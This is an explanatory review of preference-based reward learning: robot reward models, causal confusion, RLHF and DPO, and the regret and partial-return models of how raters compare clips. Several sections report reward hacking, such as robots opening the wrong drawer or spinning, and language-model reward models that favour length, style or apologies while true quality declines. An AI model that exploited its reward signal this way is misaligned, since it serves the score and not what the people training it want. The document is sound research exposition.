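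The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes two distributions of behaviour. The reward model learns from behaviour drawn from $P_0$, and training then moves the agent to $P_{\hat\pi}$, which may include behaviour that was rare or absent in the comparisons. Accuracy on $P_0$ therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on $P_{\hat\pi}$. Training also shifts the agent towards behaviour with a high score, and a behaviour can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it.

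Researchers increasingly train robots with general reward models, which take a video and an instruction as input. In *Robometer* (2026), Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained a model of the same name on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Part of its training consists of comparisons, which an algorithm generates rather than collecting them from people. The algorithm pairs a successful attempt with a failed one, a video that fits the instruction with one that doesn't, or a video with a partly rewound copy of itself, so the right answer follows from how it built the pair.

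In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer's estimate of success to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They then ran the trained policies on a physical arm. The table gives the percentage of attempts that opened the middle drawer and the percentage that failed by opening the wrong one.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: right | Simulation: wrong | Physical arm: right | Physical arm: wrong |
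|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Robometer | 27 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Actual task completion | 31 | 16 | 20 | 10 |

Robometer could barely distinguish successes from failures that involved the wrong drawer, but neither the success rate nor the usual accuracy check revealed this. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The overall figure was higher because most failures achieve almost nothing and are easy to recognise.

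A short calculation shows why both outcomes grow. Suppose training includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$, with strength $\alpha$. The policy that best balances reward and penalty produces each run $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\hat R(\tau)/\alpha}.$$

If the reward model gives 0.8 to a success, 0.7 to a wrong drawer and 0.1 to any other failure, and $\alpha = 1$, their shares change from 17%, 14% and 69% to about 27%, 20% and 54%. The model ranks all three outcomes correctly, but wrong drawers still become more common because they score far above the failures they replace.

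Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to make predictions about a second task before training, in which the robot had to stack a cube of a certain colour next to a decoy. They predicted that only one of three arrangements would cause trouble, and in that one the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%. They also repaired the drawer task by rendering each video again with all the objects the instruction did not mention back in their original places, so that moving them could earn no reward. The rate of wrong drawers then stayed close to its original level. This repair works because the instruction names the relevant object, which many goals do not allow.

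### Right answers for the wrong reason

A reward model can also go wrong on behaviour that the comparisons do cover, if it predicts the rater's answers from something that only correlates with what the rater cares about. Researchers call this causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using 52,326 comparisons per task. A program answered all of them using the true reward.

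| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a simple arm | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The simple arm folded up and spun. In the data, faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the spinning was far faster than any movement in the comparisons. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. On that side, a small distance between spoon and mouth looks the same as a small signed difference, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed difference, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

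In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failed behaviour a higher total than it gave the behaviour of an agent trained on the true reward, so the failures did not come from the algorithm that trained the agent.

Tien and colleagues tried several remedies. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, helped the simple arm a great deal but not the feeding robot, whose misleading input was also relevant. Penalising the agent for leaving the range of the data made the results worse, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty as well. In a preliminary test, they also added comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, but the policies still performed poorly, even though fresh comparisons had prevented the endless rallies in Pong.

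The agent's performance also depends on what the reward model can observe. In one version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had information about the food. Without that information, success fell to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent that also lacked this information still succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward. The comparison answers depended on information missing from the reward model's inputs, so the model learned to predict them from the inputs it had.

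The problem persists in recent models. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on comparisons in which a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger one was always red. The model predicted 98% of new answers correctly, but only 54% once the colours were swapped. A version that worked from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly choosing by colour.

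One remedy is to collect a reason with each answer, such as "the cube is larger". The algorithm splits its numerical description of a clip into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and makes the first part account for the preference. Combined with training on a second task in which the larger cube was blue, this raised accuracy after the colour swap from 54% to 82%. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the answers came with a reason. However, a program supplied the answers and reasons, whereas people may give vague reasons or ones that didn't drive their choice.

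### Trained on clips, used on single steps

The reward model is trained on whole clips, but the agent is usually trained on the model's reward for each step. Rewards of 2, 0 and 0 for three steps add up to the same partial return as 0, 0 and 2, so a comparison of whole clips can't distinguish them. They affect the agent's training very differently, however, because they reward different actions.

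The reward model often spreads reward evenly across a clip. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted learned rewards for a robot closing a box and found them almost flat within each clip, while the true reward changed markedly. They point out that training only requires the preferred clip to have the higher total, which doesn't identify the step that mattered. They then used a single expert demonstration and gave more weight to steps that resembled it. With 100 comparisons, this raised the success rate from 2% to 47%.

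*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) avoids using the model's estimates for single steps. Its model assigns each step an advantage instead of a reward, but it has the same problem, since only the sum over a clip enters the comparison. The algorithm trains the policy to imitate the actions in a fixed collection of recorded clips. It gives every action in a clip the same weight, $e^{A(\sigma)/\lambda}$, where $A(\sigma)$ is the clip's total advantage and $\lambda$ controls how much more weight the best clips get. The usual alternative weights each action by its own estimated advantage. The table shows average success over ten robot-arm tasks, with a simple neural network as the model.

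| | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all recorded behaviour equally | 46% | 57% |
| Weight single steps | 40% | 67% |
| Weight whole clips | 51% | 78% |

With 50 comparisons, the weights for single steps were so unreliable that ignoring the comparisons worked better. Taranovic and colleagues also collected 50 comparisons from each of ten people on two of the tasks. Whole-clip weights again did best, though only by a small margin on one task.

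The method gives a bad action in a good clip the same weight as the good actions. This did little harm here, since each clip came from a policy of fairly steady quality. Taranovic and colleagues expect weighting each step separately to work better where good and bad actions alternate.

A policy's success is also weak evidence that the reward it was trained on is correct. Gao and colleagues avoided one popular set of benchmark tasks because earlier work had shown that agents can earn high returns on them even when trained with incorrect rewards.

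### Language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies the same loop to language models. The prompt takes the place of the state, and the segment is the whole response, which the reward model scores once, at the end. In the standard pipeline, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO, which limits the size of each update, adjusts the model. Training also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model from before this stage. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the training signal is

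$$\hat r(x, y) - \alpha \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The penalty keeps the responses close to the kind that raters have compared. If $\alpha$ is too small, or training goes on too long, the errors seen with robots appear here too. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names length and style as features that reward models score in place of quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

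Some newer systems score responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria, instead of a model fitted to comparisons, but this doesn't remove the problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions at first improved on both its training rubric and a separate, more trusted score. The trusted score peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), refitting the reward model on new human feedback slows this kind of decline, but each further round helps less.

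### Skipping the reward model

Researchers can also fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues report that hardly anyone did this for a long time, until work on language models revived the idea. A separate reward model has practical advantages, since they can test it on its own and use it to score behaviour that nobody has compared.

The best-known direct method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, with the reference model as $\pi_0$, and solves it for the reward:

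$$\hat r(x, y) = \alpha \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two of them. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$P(y^1 \succ y^2) = \Lambda\left(\alpha \ln \frac{\pi(y^1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^1 \mid x)} - \alpha \ln \frac{\pi(y^2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^2 \mid x)}\right).$$

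DPO applies the usual loss directly to the policy. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a policy that has doubled the probability of the first response and halved that of the second predicts that the rater will choose the first about 67% of the time. There is no separate reward model to exploit, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that DPO's results decline similarly when the policy drifts far from the reference model.

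Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues published in 2024, does something similar for segments with many actions. It scores a segment by summing the log probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. When training also rewards varied behaviour, an action's log probability under the best policy is proportional to its advantage, so the method in effect assumes that raters compare advantages. In the tests by Taranovic and colleagues, it succeeded 68% of the time with 500 comparisons but did worse than plain imitation with 50.

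DPO and contrastive preference learning don't need a reward model, but they still need a model of how raters choose. DPO assumes that raters compare total rewards, and contrastive preference learning assumes that they compare advantages. If the method's assumption is wrong, the error carries over to the policy.

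## Choosing what a comparison is taken to measure

Of the hundred raters at the pond, 73 preferred the step onto the ice, although both steps earn the same reward. A model based on partial returns can explain this only by giving the step onto the ice about one extra point. Other preference models leave the reward unchanged and attribute the answers to what the raters expected to happen next.

### Three scores for the same clip

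These models all use the same logistic curve. They differ in the score $f(\sigma)$ that they assume a rater gives to a segment:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \Lambda\big(f(\sigma^1) - f(\sigma^2)\big).$$

| Score | Formula | What the rater has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | What happens in the clip and how much each event is worth |
| Negated regret | $-\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$ | How much worse each action is than the best one available |
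| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + V(s_k)$ | What happens in the clip, plus some estimate of the reward still to come |

The asterisk means that the agent follows the best possible policy from then on, so $V^*(s)$ is the most reward it can expect from state $s$ onward. The best action in a state has a regret of zero, and every other action has a positive regret.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret because partial return predicts odd preferences between short clips. In one of their examples, the first clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and in the second a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The scrape reduces the reward and the crash hasn't happened yet, so a rater who only added up rewards would prefer the first clip. In chess, where the only reward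 comes at the end, such a rater would be indifferent between any two clips from the middle of a game.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposed bootstrapped return, in which $V(s_k)$ is the return the rater expects after the last state. This estimate may be wrong, and the rater need not assume that the agent will act well.

For some pairs of clips, it makes no difference which score the rater uses. If every action has a certain result, then $Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$, where $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$. The values of the states in the middle cancel, and the regret of the whole segment becomes

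$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})\big] = V^*(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t - V^*(s_k).$$

If both clips start in the same state, $V^*(s_0)$ is the same for both and cancels, leaving the bootstrapped return of a rater with correct expectations. If both clips also run until the task ends, no reward can follow, so $V^*(s_k) = 0$ and only the partial returns are left. On the pond with safe ice, the complete crossing returns 8 and the complete land route returns 7, so all three models predict that 73% of raters prefer the crossing.

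The preference models can therefore disagree when clips stop early, start in different states or involve chance. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out that most training of language models treats a response as a single decision, which in effect removes the differences between the preference models. They expect the choice of preference model to matter more when language models learn from longer sequences of decisions.

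### What the models predict at the pond

The two opening steps each have a partial return of −1, so under that measure the probability of preferring the ice is 0.5. A rater who knows that the ice is safe expects 9 more points after reaching M and 8 more after reaching L1. The step onto the ice then has a regret of 0 and a bootstrapped return of 8, while the step onto the road has a regret of 1 and a bootstrapped return of 7. The ice is better by one point on both measures, so the probability of preferring it is $\Lambda(1) \approx 0.73$ under either one.

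A rater who thinks the ice fails half the time expects a return of −1 after M. The bootstrapped returns become −2 and 7, and the regrets as this rater sees them are 9 and 0. The probability of preferring the ice falls to $\Lambda(-9) \approx 0.0001$. The first two rows of the table show these results, and the other two rows compare clips on which regret and bootstrapped return disagree.

| First clip, compared with second clip | The rater thinks the ice | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
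|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to M, with S to L1 | always holds | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| S to M, with S to L1 | fails half the time | 50% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| L2 to goal, with S to L1 | fails half the time | over 99.99% | 50% | 88% |
| M to goal, with a fall after M | fails half the time | almost 100% | 50% | almost 100% |

The first row explains the 73 votes without any extra reward for the step onto the ice. Raters should split about 73 to 27 if they share the true reward, know that the ice is safe and judge by where the robot is heading.

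These predictions depend heavily on what the raters believe. If a rater thinks the ice fails with probability $p$, the two steps differ by $1 - 20p$ points. The predicted share choosing the ice is 69% at $p = 0.01$, 50% at 0.05, and 27% at 0.1. On this scale, no belief about the ice can produce a share above 73%, so for 73% to choose it, nearly all the raters must have thought it safe. But if raters choose more consistently than the formula assumes, 73 who trust the ice and 27 who don't would give the same result.

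The raters' belief also doesn't have to be true. If the ice is thin but all the raters think it is safe, 73 of them will still prefer it. An algorithm that is given the fact that the ice is thin, and models the raters as knowing this too, would predict about one vote in 8,000 for the ice.

In the third row, both clips show the best action available, so their regrets are equal. Bootstrapped return is higher for the robot that is reaching the goal than for the one that has only just set out, because the first robot is better off. Regret measures only how well each robot chose. In the fourth row, both robots make the same move from the same place, but one reaches the goal and the other, through bad luck, falls through the ice. Their regrets are equal, so the regret model predicts that a rater has no preference between the two clips.

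### What unlimited answers can reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which preference model would make people's answers most informative if people followed it exactly. Suppose raters compare every possible pair of clips of some fixed length, infinitely often. A preference model is identifiable if every reward function that best fits their answers leads to the same best policies as the true reward, even if the rewards themselves differ.

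They proved that regret is identifiable. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward function reproduces the probability of every answer, so it ranks all clips in the same order as the true reward. Regret can't fall below zero, and it equals zero only when every action in the clip is the best one available, so the top-ranked clips are exactly those that contain only best actions. Because the data include every possible clip, these top-ranked clips show which actions are best in each state and therefore determine the best policies. The proof works whether or not raters make mistakes, provided they prefer the clip with lower regret more than half the time.

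Partial return has no such guarantee in three settings.

Suppose a safe action always earns 0, and a gamble has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. A rater who consistently prefers higher partial returns ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss third. The ranking is the same whether the win is worth 9 or 11, even though the gamble is worth taking only at 11. A rater who judges by regret compares the actions instead of their outcomes, and so prefers the gamble at 11 and the safe action at 9.

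The problem can also arise when nothing is random. Suppose the agent can leave at once with a penalty of 2 or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step has a penalty of 0.9, for a total of 1.8, and worse if each has a penalty of 1.5, for a total of 3. In both cases, a rater who sees one step at a time prefers a detour step to the immediate exit.

Real raters make mistakes, and under the logistic formula the frequency of these mistakes would reveal how much better one option is than the other. Knox and colleagues reply that this works only if people's mistakes closely follow the assumed formula, and that an algorithm should not have to rely on that.

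**Runs of different lengths.** If raters compare partial returns, adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward cannot change their answers about equally long clips, but it can change which route is best. If raters compare regret, the constant does change their answers. With safe ice, the crossing's lead over the land route becomes $1 - c$, so the probability that a rater prefers the first step onto the ice is $\Lambda(1 - c)$. This falls from 73% at $c = 0$ to 27% at $c = 2$, where the land route is better.

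Knox and colleagues fixed part of the problem with partial return by setting the reward after the end of a run to zero and including clips in which the run ends early. A clip with one real step and two empty ones then contains the constant only once, so the constant no longer cancels. But this fix relies on raters also treating the time after the end as worth nothing. They may value that time if, for instance, finishing early frees the agent for other work.

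Suppose an agent can take 5 points now or wait one step for 8. It should wait only if its discount factor is above 0.625. If raters compare single steps by partial return, the discount factor doesn't affect their answers, so an algorithm that doesn't already know it cannot learn it from them. A rater who judges waiting by its regret has to take the discount factor into account even for a single step.

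Knox and colleagues then tested both models with limited data on 100 randomly generated grid worlds. Each model learned from answers it had generated itself. After 30 answers, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy in 83 worlds and the partial return model in 73. After 3,000 answers, the figures were 96 and 91. The partial return model did much worse in some worlds with gambles. When a gamble either won 1,000 points or lost 50, the partial return model failed in all ten worlds, while the regret model succeeded in all of them.

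These results assume that raters follow the model. They give a reason to want people to judge by regret, but they don't show that people do.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The raters watched a delivery van move around a ten-by-ten map. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the run. It lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. A coin on a square added 1 point and a roadblock subtracted 1. Nothing on the map involved chance.

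The instructions gave these rewards in dollars and told raters to earn as much as possible. The raters then practiced driving the van, first on maps that each taught one or two rules and then twice on the map used in the study. Afterward, each rater compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

Of the 143 people who took part, 58 scored too low on a quiz about the rules to be kept. Another 35 had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Removing both groups left 50 people and 1,812 answers. This filter makes sense for a study that needs raters to share a known reward, but it favours the regret model, because the remaining raters understood the task unusually well.

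Knox and colleagues gave each model the true reward function, fitted only the scale, and measured how well the model predicted answers not used in the fitting. The last column converts the loss into the probability that a model typically gave to the rater's actual answer.

| Model | Loss per answer | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
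| Free weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret fits better than partial return, though all the probabilities are fairly low, partly because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. Allowing for a share of completely random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve the fit of any model.

The model in the last row weights the three parts of regret separately. With the weight of partial return set to 1, the best weights were 0.94 for the value of the last state and −0.53 for the value of the first. These two weights would be 1 and −1 under regret, 0 and 0 under partial return, and 1 and 0 under bootstrapped return with correct expectations. The raters therefore gave almost full weight to where the van ended up but only about half the weight that regret gives to where it started, which puts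 them about midway between regret and bootstrapped return on this measure.

A simpler check supports the main finding. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, raters still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. Only two groups of pairs were large and varied enough to test, and the rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both.

### From better predictions to better policies

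A model that predicts answers better doesn't necessarily lead to a better agent, so Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the human answers. This is harder with regret because the true reward is unknown, so the algorithm has to calculate $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for each candidate reward function. Calculating them exactly means solving the whole task again every time the candidate changes.

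As a shortcut, the researchers calculated the best policies for many randomly chosen reward functions before looking at the answers. For each policy, they recorded how much of every rewarded feature, such as coins or stretches of brick road, the van would encounter from each state. Given a new candidate reward, the algorithm multiplies these amounts by the candidate's weights and uses roughly the highest total as the state's value. It never had access to a policy that was optimal for the true reward. The method still took longer than fitting partial returns. Because the loss fluctuated during training, they kept the reward function with the lowest loss instead of the last one.

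With about 180 or more human answers, the regret and partial return models both always produced nearly optimal policies, and the regret model's policies usually earned slightly more. With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model produced nearly optimal policies more often. Knox and colleagues also tested a version of partial return that adds the value of the last state. This sum equals bootstrapped return when the rater's beliefs are correct. The regret model did as well as this version or better with every amount of data.

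The partial return model did this well only because the researchers ran a second round of data collection designed to include pairs that this model needs. That round supplied about a fifth of the answers. Without it, the partial return model's policy scored −12.7 on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible policy, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999. Leaving out only the pairs with runs that ended early produced the same two scores. Without those pairs, the constant is arbitrary, and with the wrong one, driving around forever can earn a higher total reward than making the delivery.

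### Can a rater recognise the best action?

To judge a clip by its regret, a rater has to know how well the agent could have done. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people will be worse at this in areas they know less about. They point out that methods that learn from demonstrations often similarly assume that people can perform a task almost optimally. They also designed the delivery task so that bad behaviour would be easy to see but the best move would be hard to work out from most squares. Regret still predicted the raters' answers better than partial return did. This is a fair reply for a small map whose rules the raters had just learned, but it is less convincing for tasks that people don't understand well.

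Marklund and Van Roy object that people build AI systems partly to make decisions that people cannot make well. If a rater has a false belief about the environment and the algorithm treats it as correct, the algorithm may infer a reward that doesn't match what the rater values. Bootstrapped return instead fits the rater's expectations along with the reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that under certain conditions this recovers what the rater values even when the expectations are wrong. The drawback is that the algorithm has more to learn from the same answers.

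Two rival models from 2026 replace the best possible policy with the one that the rater is watching. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume that raters add up the rewards in a clip before its last action and then estimate what will follow from that action if the agent carries on as before. Leaving out discounting, the score for a clip with $L$ actions is

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{L-1} r(s_t, a_t) + Q^{\pi}(s_L, a_L) + \xi,$$

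where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the clip and $\xi$ is the rater's error, which may be systematic but has a known limit. They argue that a rater may not know the best policy but can extrapolate from what the agent is doing. A person would prefer an agent that is approaching its goal to one that is moving away, for example, even if both are on average equally far from it during the clip.

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) keep the comparison with the best policy but measure the regret of a step as $V^*(s) - Q^{\mu}(s, a)$, where $\mu$ is the policy that continues the run. A good step therefore has higher regret if poor steps follow it. When two single steps start from the same state, $V^*(s)$ cancels, so both models rank the steps in the same order, apart from the effects of rater error and the penalty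 for drift that Kim and colleagues include.

Kim and colleagues apply their model to unfinished chains of reasoning. They argue that a person who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead, and they cite psychological research on both. Language models trained this way did better on tests of mathematical reasoning and on human preference data. These results show that the method is useful, but they don't establish that it accurately describes how people choose.

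What the rater believes about the agent may matter too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers raters who judge by what they think the agent will be able to do after training.

Assuming regret can also be a mistake when raters compare partial returns. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two states, one good and one bad, in which the agent can either stay or move to the other state. Staying in the good state gives a slightly negative reward, moving out of it gives zero, and every step that starts in the bad state gives −1. A rater who compares single steps by partial return slightly prefers moving out of the good state, because that step has the higher reward. An algorithm that treats this preference as a comparison of regret ranks moving as the better decision, so its agent leaves the good state. Bootstrapped return can handle such a rater, because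 setting $V$ to zero everywhere turns it into partial return.

Knox and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their simulated grid worlds. Each model worked best on answers that it had generated itself. When the model didn't match the answers, fitting partial returns to answers based on regret worked better than the reverse.

### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

The fourth row of the pond table looks like a serious problem for regret. Few people would be indifferent between a robot that reaches the goal and one that falls through the ice, even if both made the same choice. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a rater who judges by regret would disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even when the clip shows it winning.

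They suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, and that training and the way the question is asked influence which they do. For raters who judge outcomes, they suggest using the simplified formula for regret even where chance is involved. It scores a clip by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V^*(s_k) - V^*(s_0),$$

which is the change in the return the agent can expect. If the ice fails half the time, the step from M to the goal raises the expected return by 10, and the fall lowers it by 10. A rater who uses this score would clearly prefer the successful crossing.

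The delivery study could not distinguish between the two formulas, because they are identical when the outcome of every move is certain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore added tunnels to the delivery map. A van that enters one comes out of a randomly chosen tunnel elsewhere. Entering a tunnel is a good gamble when the van is far from its destination and a bad one when it is close. Ten raters answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" The change in expected return correctly predicted 67.8% of their answers, and regret predicted 65.9%.

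With ten raters, a difference of two percentage points is too small to show which formula is right. Both clips in a pair began in the same state, so the test could not measure how much weight people give to the starting state. For such pairs, the change in expected return is equivalent to bootstrapped return with correct expectations.

### Other maps and other raters

The original human data came from a single map with no randomness, which is a narrow basis for a general claim about how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have since collected several new sets of answers, mainly to see whether they could influence how people judge. Each experiment included a control group they did not try to influence. The table gives the percentage of the control groups' answers that each model predicted correctly when it always chose the clip with the better score.

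| Control group | Raters | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery map, clips chosen as in the first study | 42 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Delivery map, clips of random moves | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Delivery map, clips of random moves, second group | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| Spaceship map with different rewards | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |

Regret did better in all four groups. The second and third rows are especially useful because their clips showed random moves, so the result does not depend on Knox and colleagues selecting pairs on which the models disagree. The fourth row shows that the result holds for a second reward function. However, the two research teams overlap, three of the groups are small, and both tasks take place on a grid. Raters in every group also learned the rewards and rules and practised the task first. That is good preparation for judging by regret, but people who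 rate robots or written answers seldom get it.

Some evidence from robotics suggests that people don't simply add up rewards, though it is less clear what they do instead. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot while the screen displayed each clip's total reward. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the robot's movements in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. They may have thought that clumsy movement would cause trouble later, or they may have disliked it for its own sake. If they disliked it for its own sake, the study's true reward left out something they cared about, and changing the preference model would not add it.

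Other researchers have begun to use regret without retesting it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream models. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites Knox and colleagues to justify using the change in expected return to generate its simulated raters' answers. Experiments with simulated raters can show how an algorithm performs if people judge by regret, but they don't test whether people do.

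## What happens when judgements about the future are read as reward

Regret can explain the vote at the pond without any extra reward for the step onto the ice. Most systems nevertheless assume that raters judge by partial return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) asked what such a system learns if its raters instead judge by regret and have correct beliefs about the environment.

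### What the algorithm fits

Both preference models add up a quantity $g$ over the steps of each clip and put the difference between the two sums through the same logistic curve. Under partial return, $g$ is the reward. Under regret, $g$ is the optimal advantage $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, the negative of the step's regret. The loss is also the same, so an algorithm that fits $g$ directly does the same calculation in either case.

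Take clips of a single step. With unlimited answers, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies, so any two steps $x$ and $y$ satisfy

$$\hat g(x) - \hat g(y) = A^*(x) - A^*(y), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \hat g = A^* + c$$

for some constant $c$. The designer takes $\hat g$ for a reward function and trains an agent to maximise its total, but it is the optimal advantage function plus a constant.

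On safe ice, the step onto the ice has an advantage of 0 and the step onto the road has an advantage of −1, which matches the difference of about one point that the algorithm fitted to the 73 votes. Every later step has an advantage of 0 because the robot has only one available action. This includes the step that reaches the goal, which earns 9 in the true reward. The fitted function therefore still shows which way to go from S, but no longer shows that reaching the goal is valuable.

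### Why the mistake is often harmless

Suppose the fit is exact and $c = 0$. In every state, the best action scores 0 and every worse action scores less. No run can total more than 0, and the agent can always get 0 by choosing the best action at each step. The value of every state is therefore 0, and the return from an action is just its own score:

$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + 0.$$

The best policies are exactly those that are best for the true reward. At the pond, crossing totals 0 and going round totals −1, so the robot correctly crosses the safe ice. The discount factor used in training doesn't matter, because everything that comes later is worth 0.

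The mistake can even speed up training. Knox and colleagues fitted functions to 100,000 error-free, regret-based answers in each of 100 small grid worlds, then used those functions as the reward for agents learning by trial and error. These agents learned faster than agents trained on the true reward, because each action's score already reflected its later consequences. A similar effect may have helped the human-trained driver in Enduro.

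Training was also unnecessary. An agent that picked the highest-scoring action in each state did better than all the agents that had to learn, because it avoided the mistakes they made while learning. Knox and colleagues suggest these results may explain why assuming partial return works so well in practice, even though it describes people's choices poorly.

### Reward shaping

Programmers often add hints to a reward to speed up learning, such as a bonus for moving towards the goal. A careless hint can change which policy is best, for instance if the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by retreating and approaching again. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a safe way to add hints. The programmer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the change in potential to each reward:

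$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With discounting, the middle term becomes $\gamma\Phi(s')$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a complete run, the potentials of all states except the first and last cancel. The potential of a state that ends the run must be 0, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and the first state does not depend on the policy, so the hints change every policy's return by the same amount.

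*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement of this result by noting that individual steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its return by going round the loop. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that this guarantee holds for any dynamics, so the shaping rewards remain safe if the environment changes.

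Ng and colleagues singled out $V^*$ as a particularly good potential. If every action has a certain result, adding the change in $V^*$ turns the reward into the optimal advantage. If chance is involved, the shaped reward depends on what happens after the action, whereas the advantage is the average over everything that could happen:

$$A^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s') + V^*(s') - V^*(s)\big].$$

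This average doesn't matter as long as the dynamics stay the same, but if they change, it can make an advantage function fail where a shaped reward would not.

### Agents that never finish, or finish too soon

A fitted function is rarely exact. It includes the arbitrary constant $c$, and with limited data its errors also differ between states, so the best action may score 0.3 in one state and −0.2 in another. Adding the same amount to every action's score in a state doesn't affect an agent that picks the highest-scoring action, but it may greatly change the behaviour of one that maximises its total score over time.

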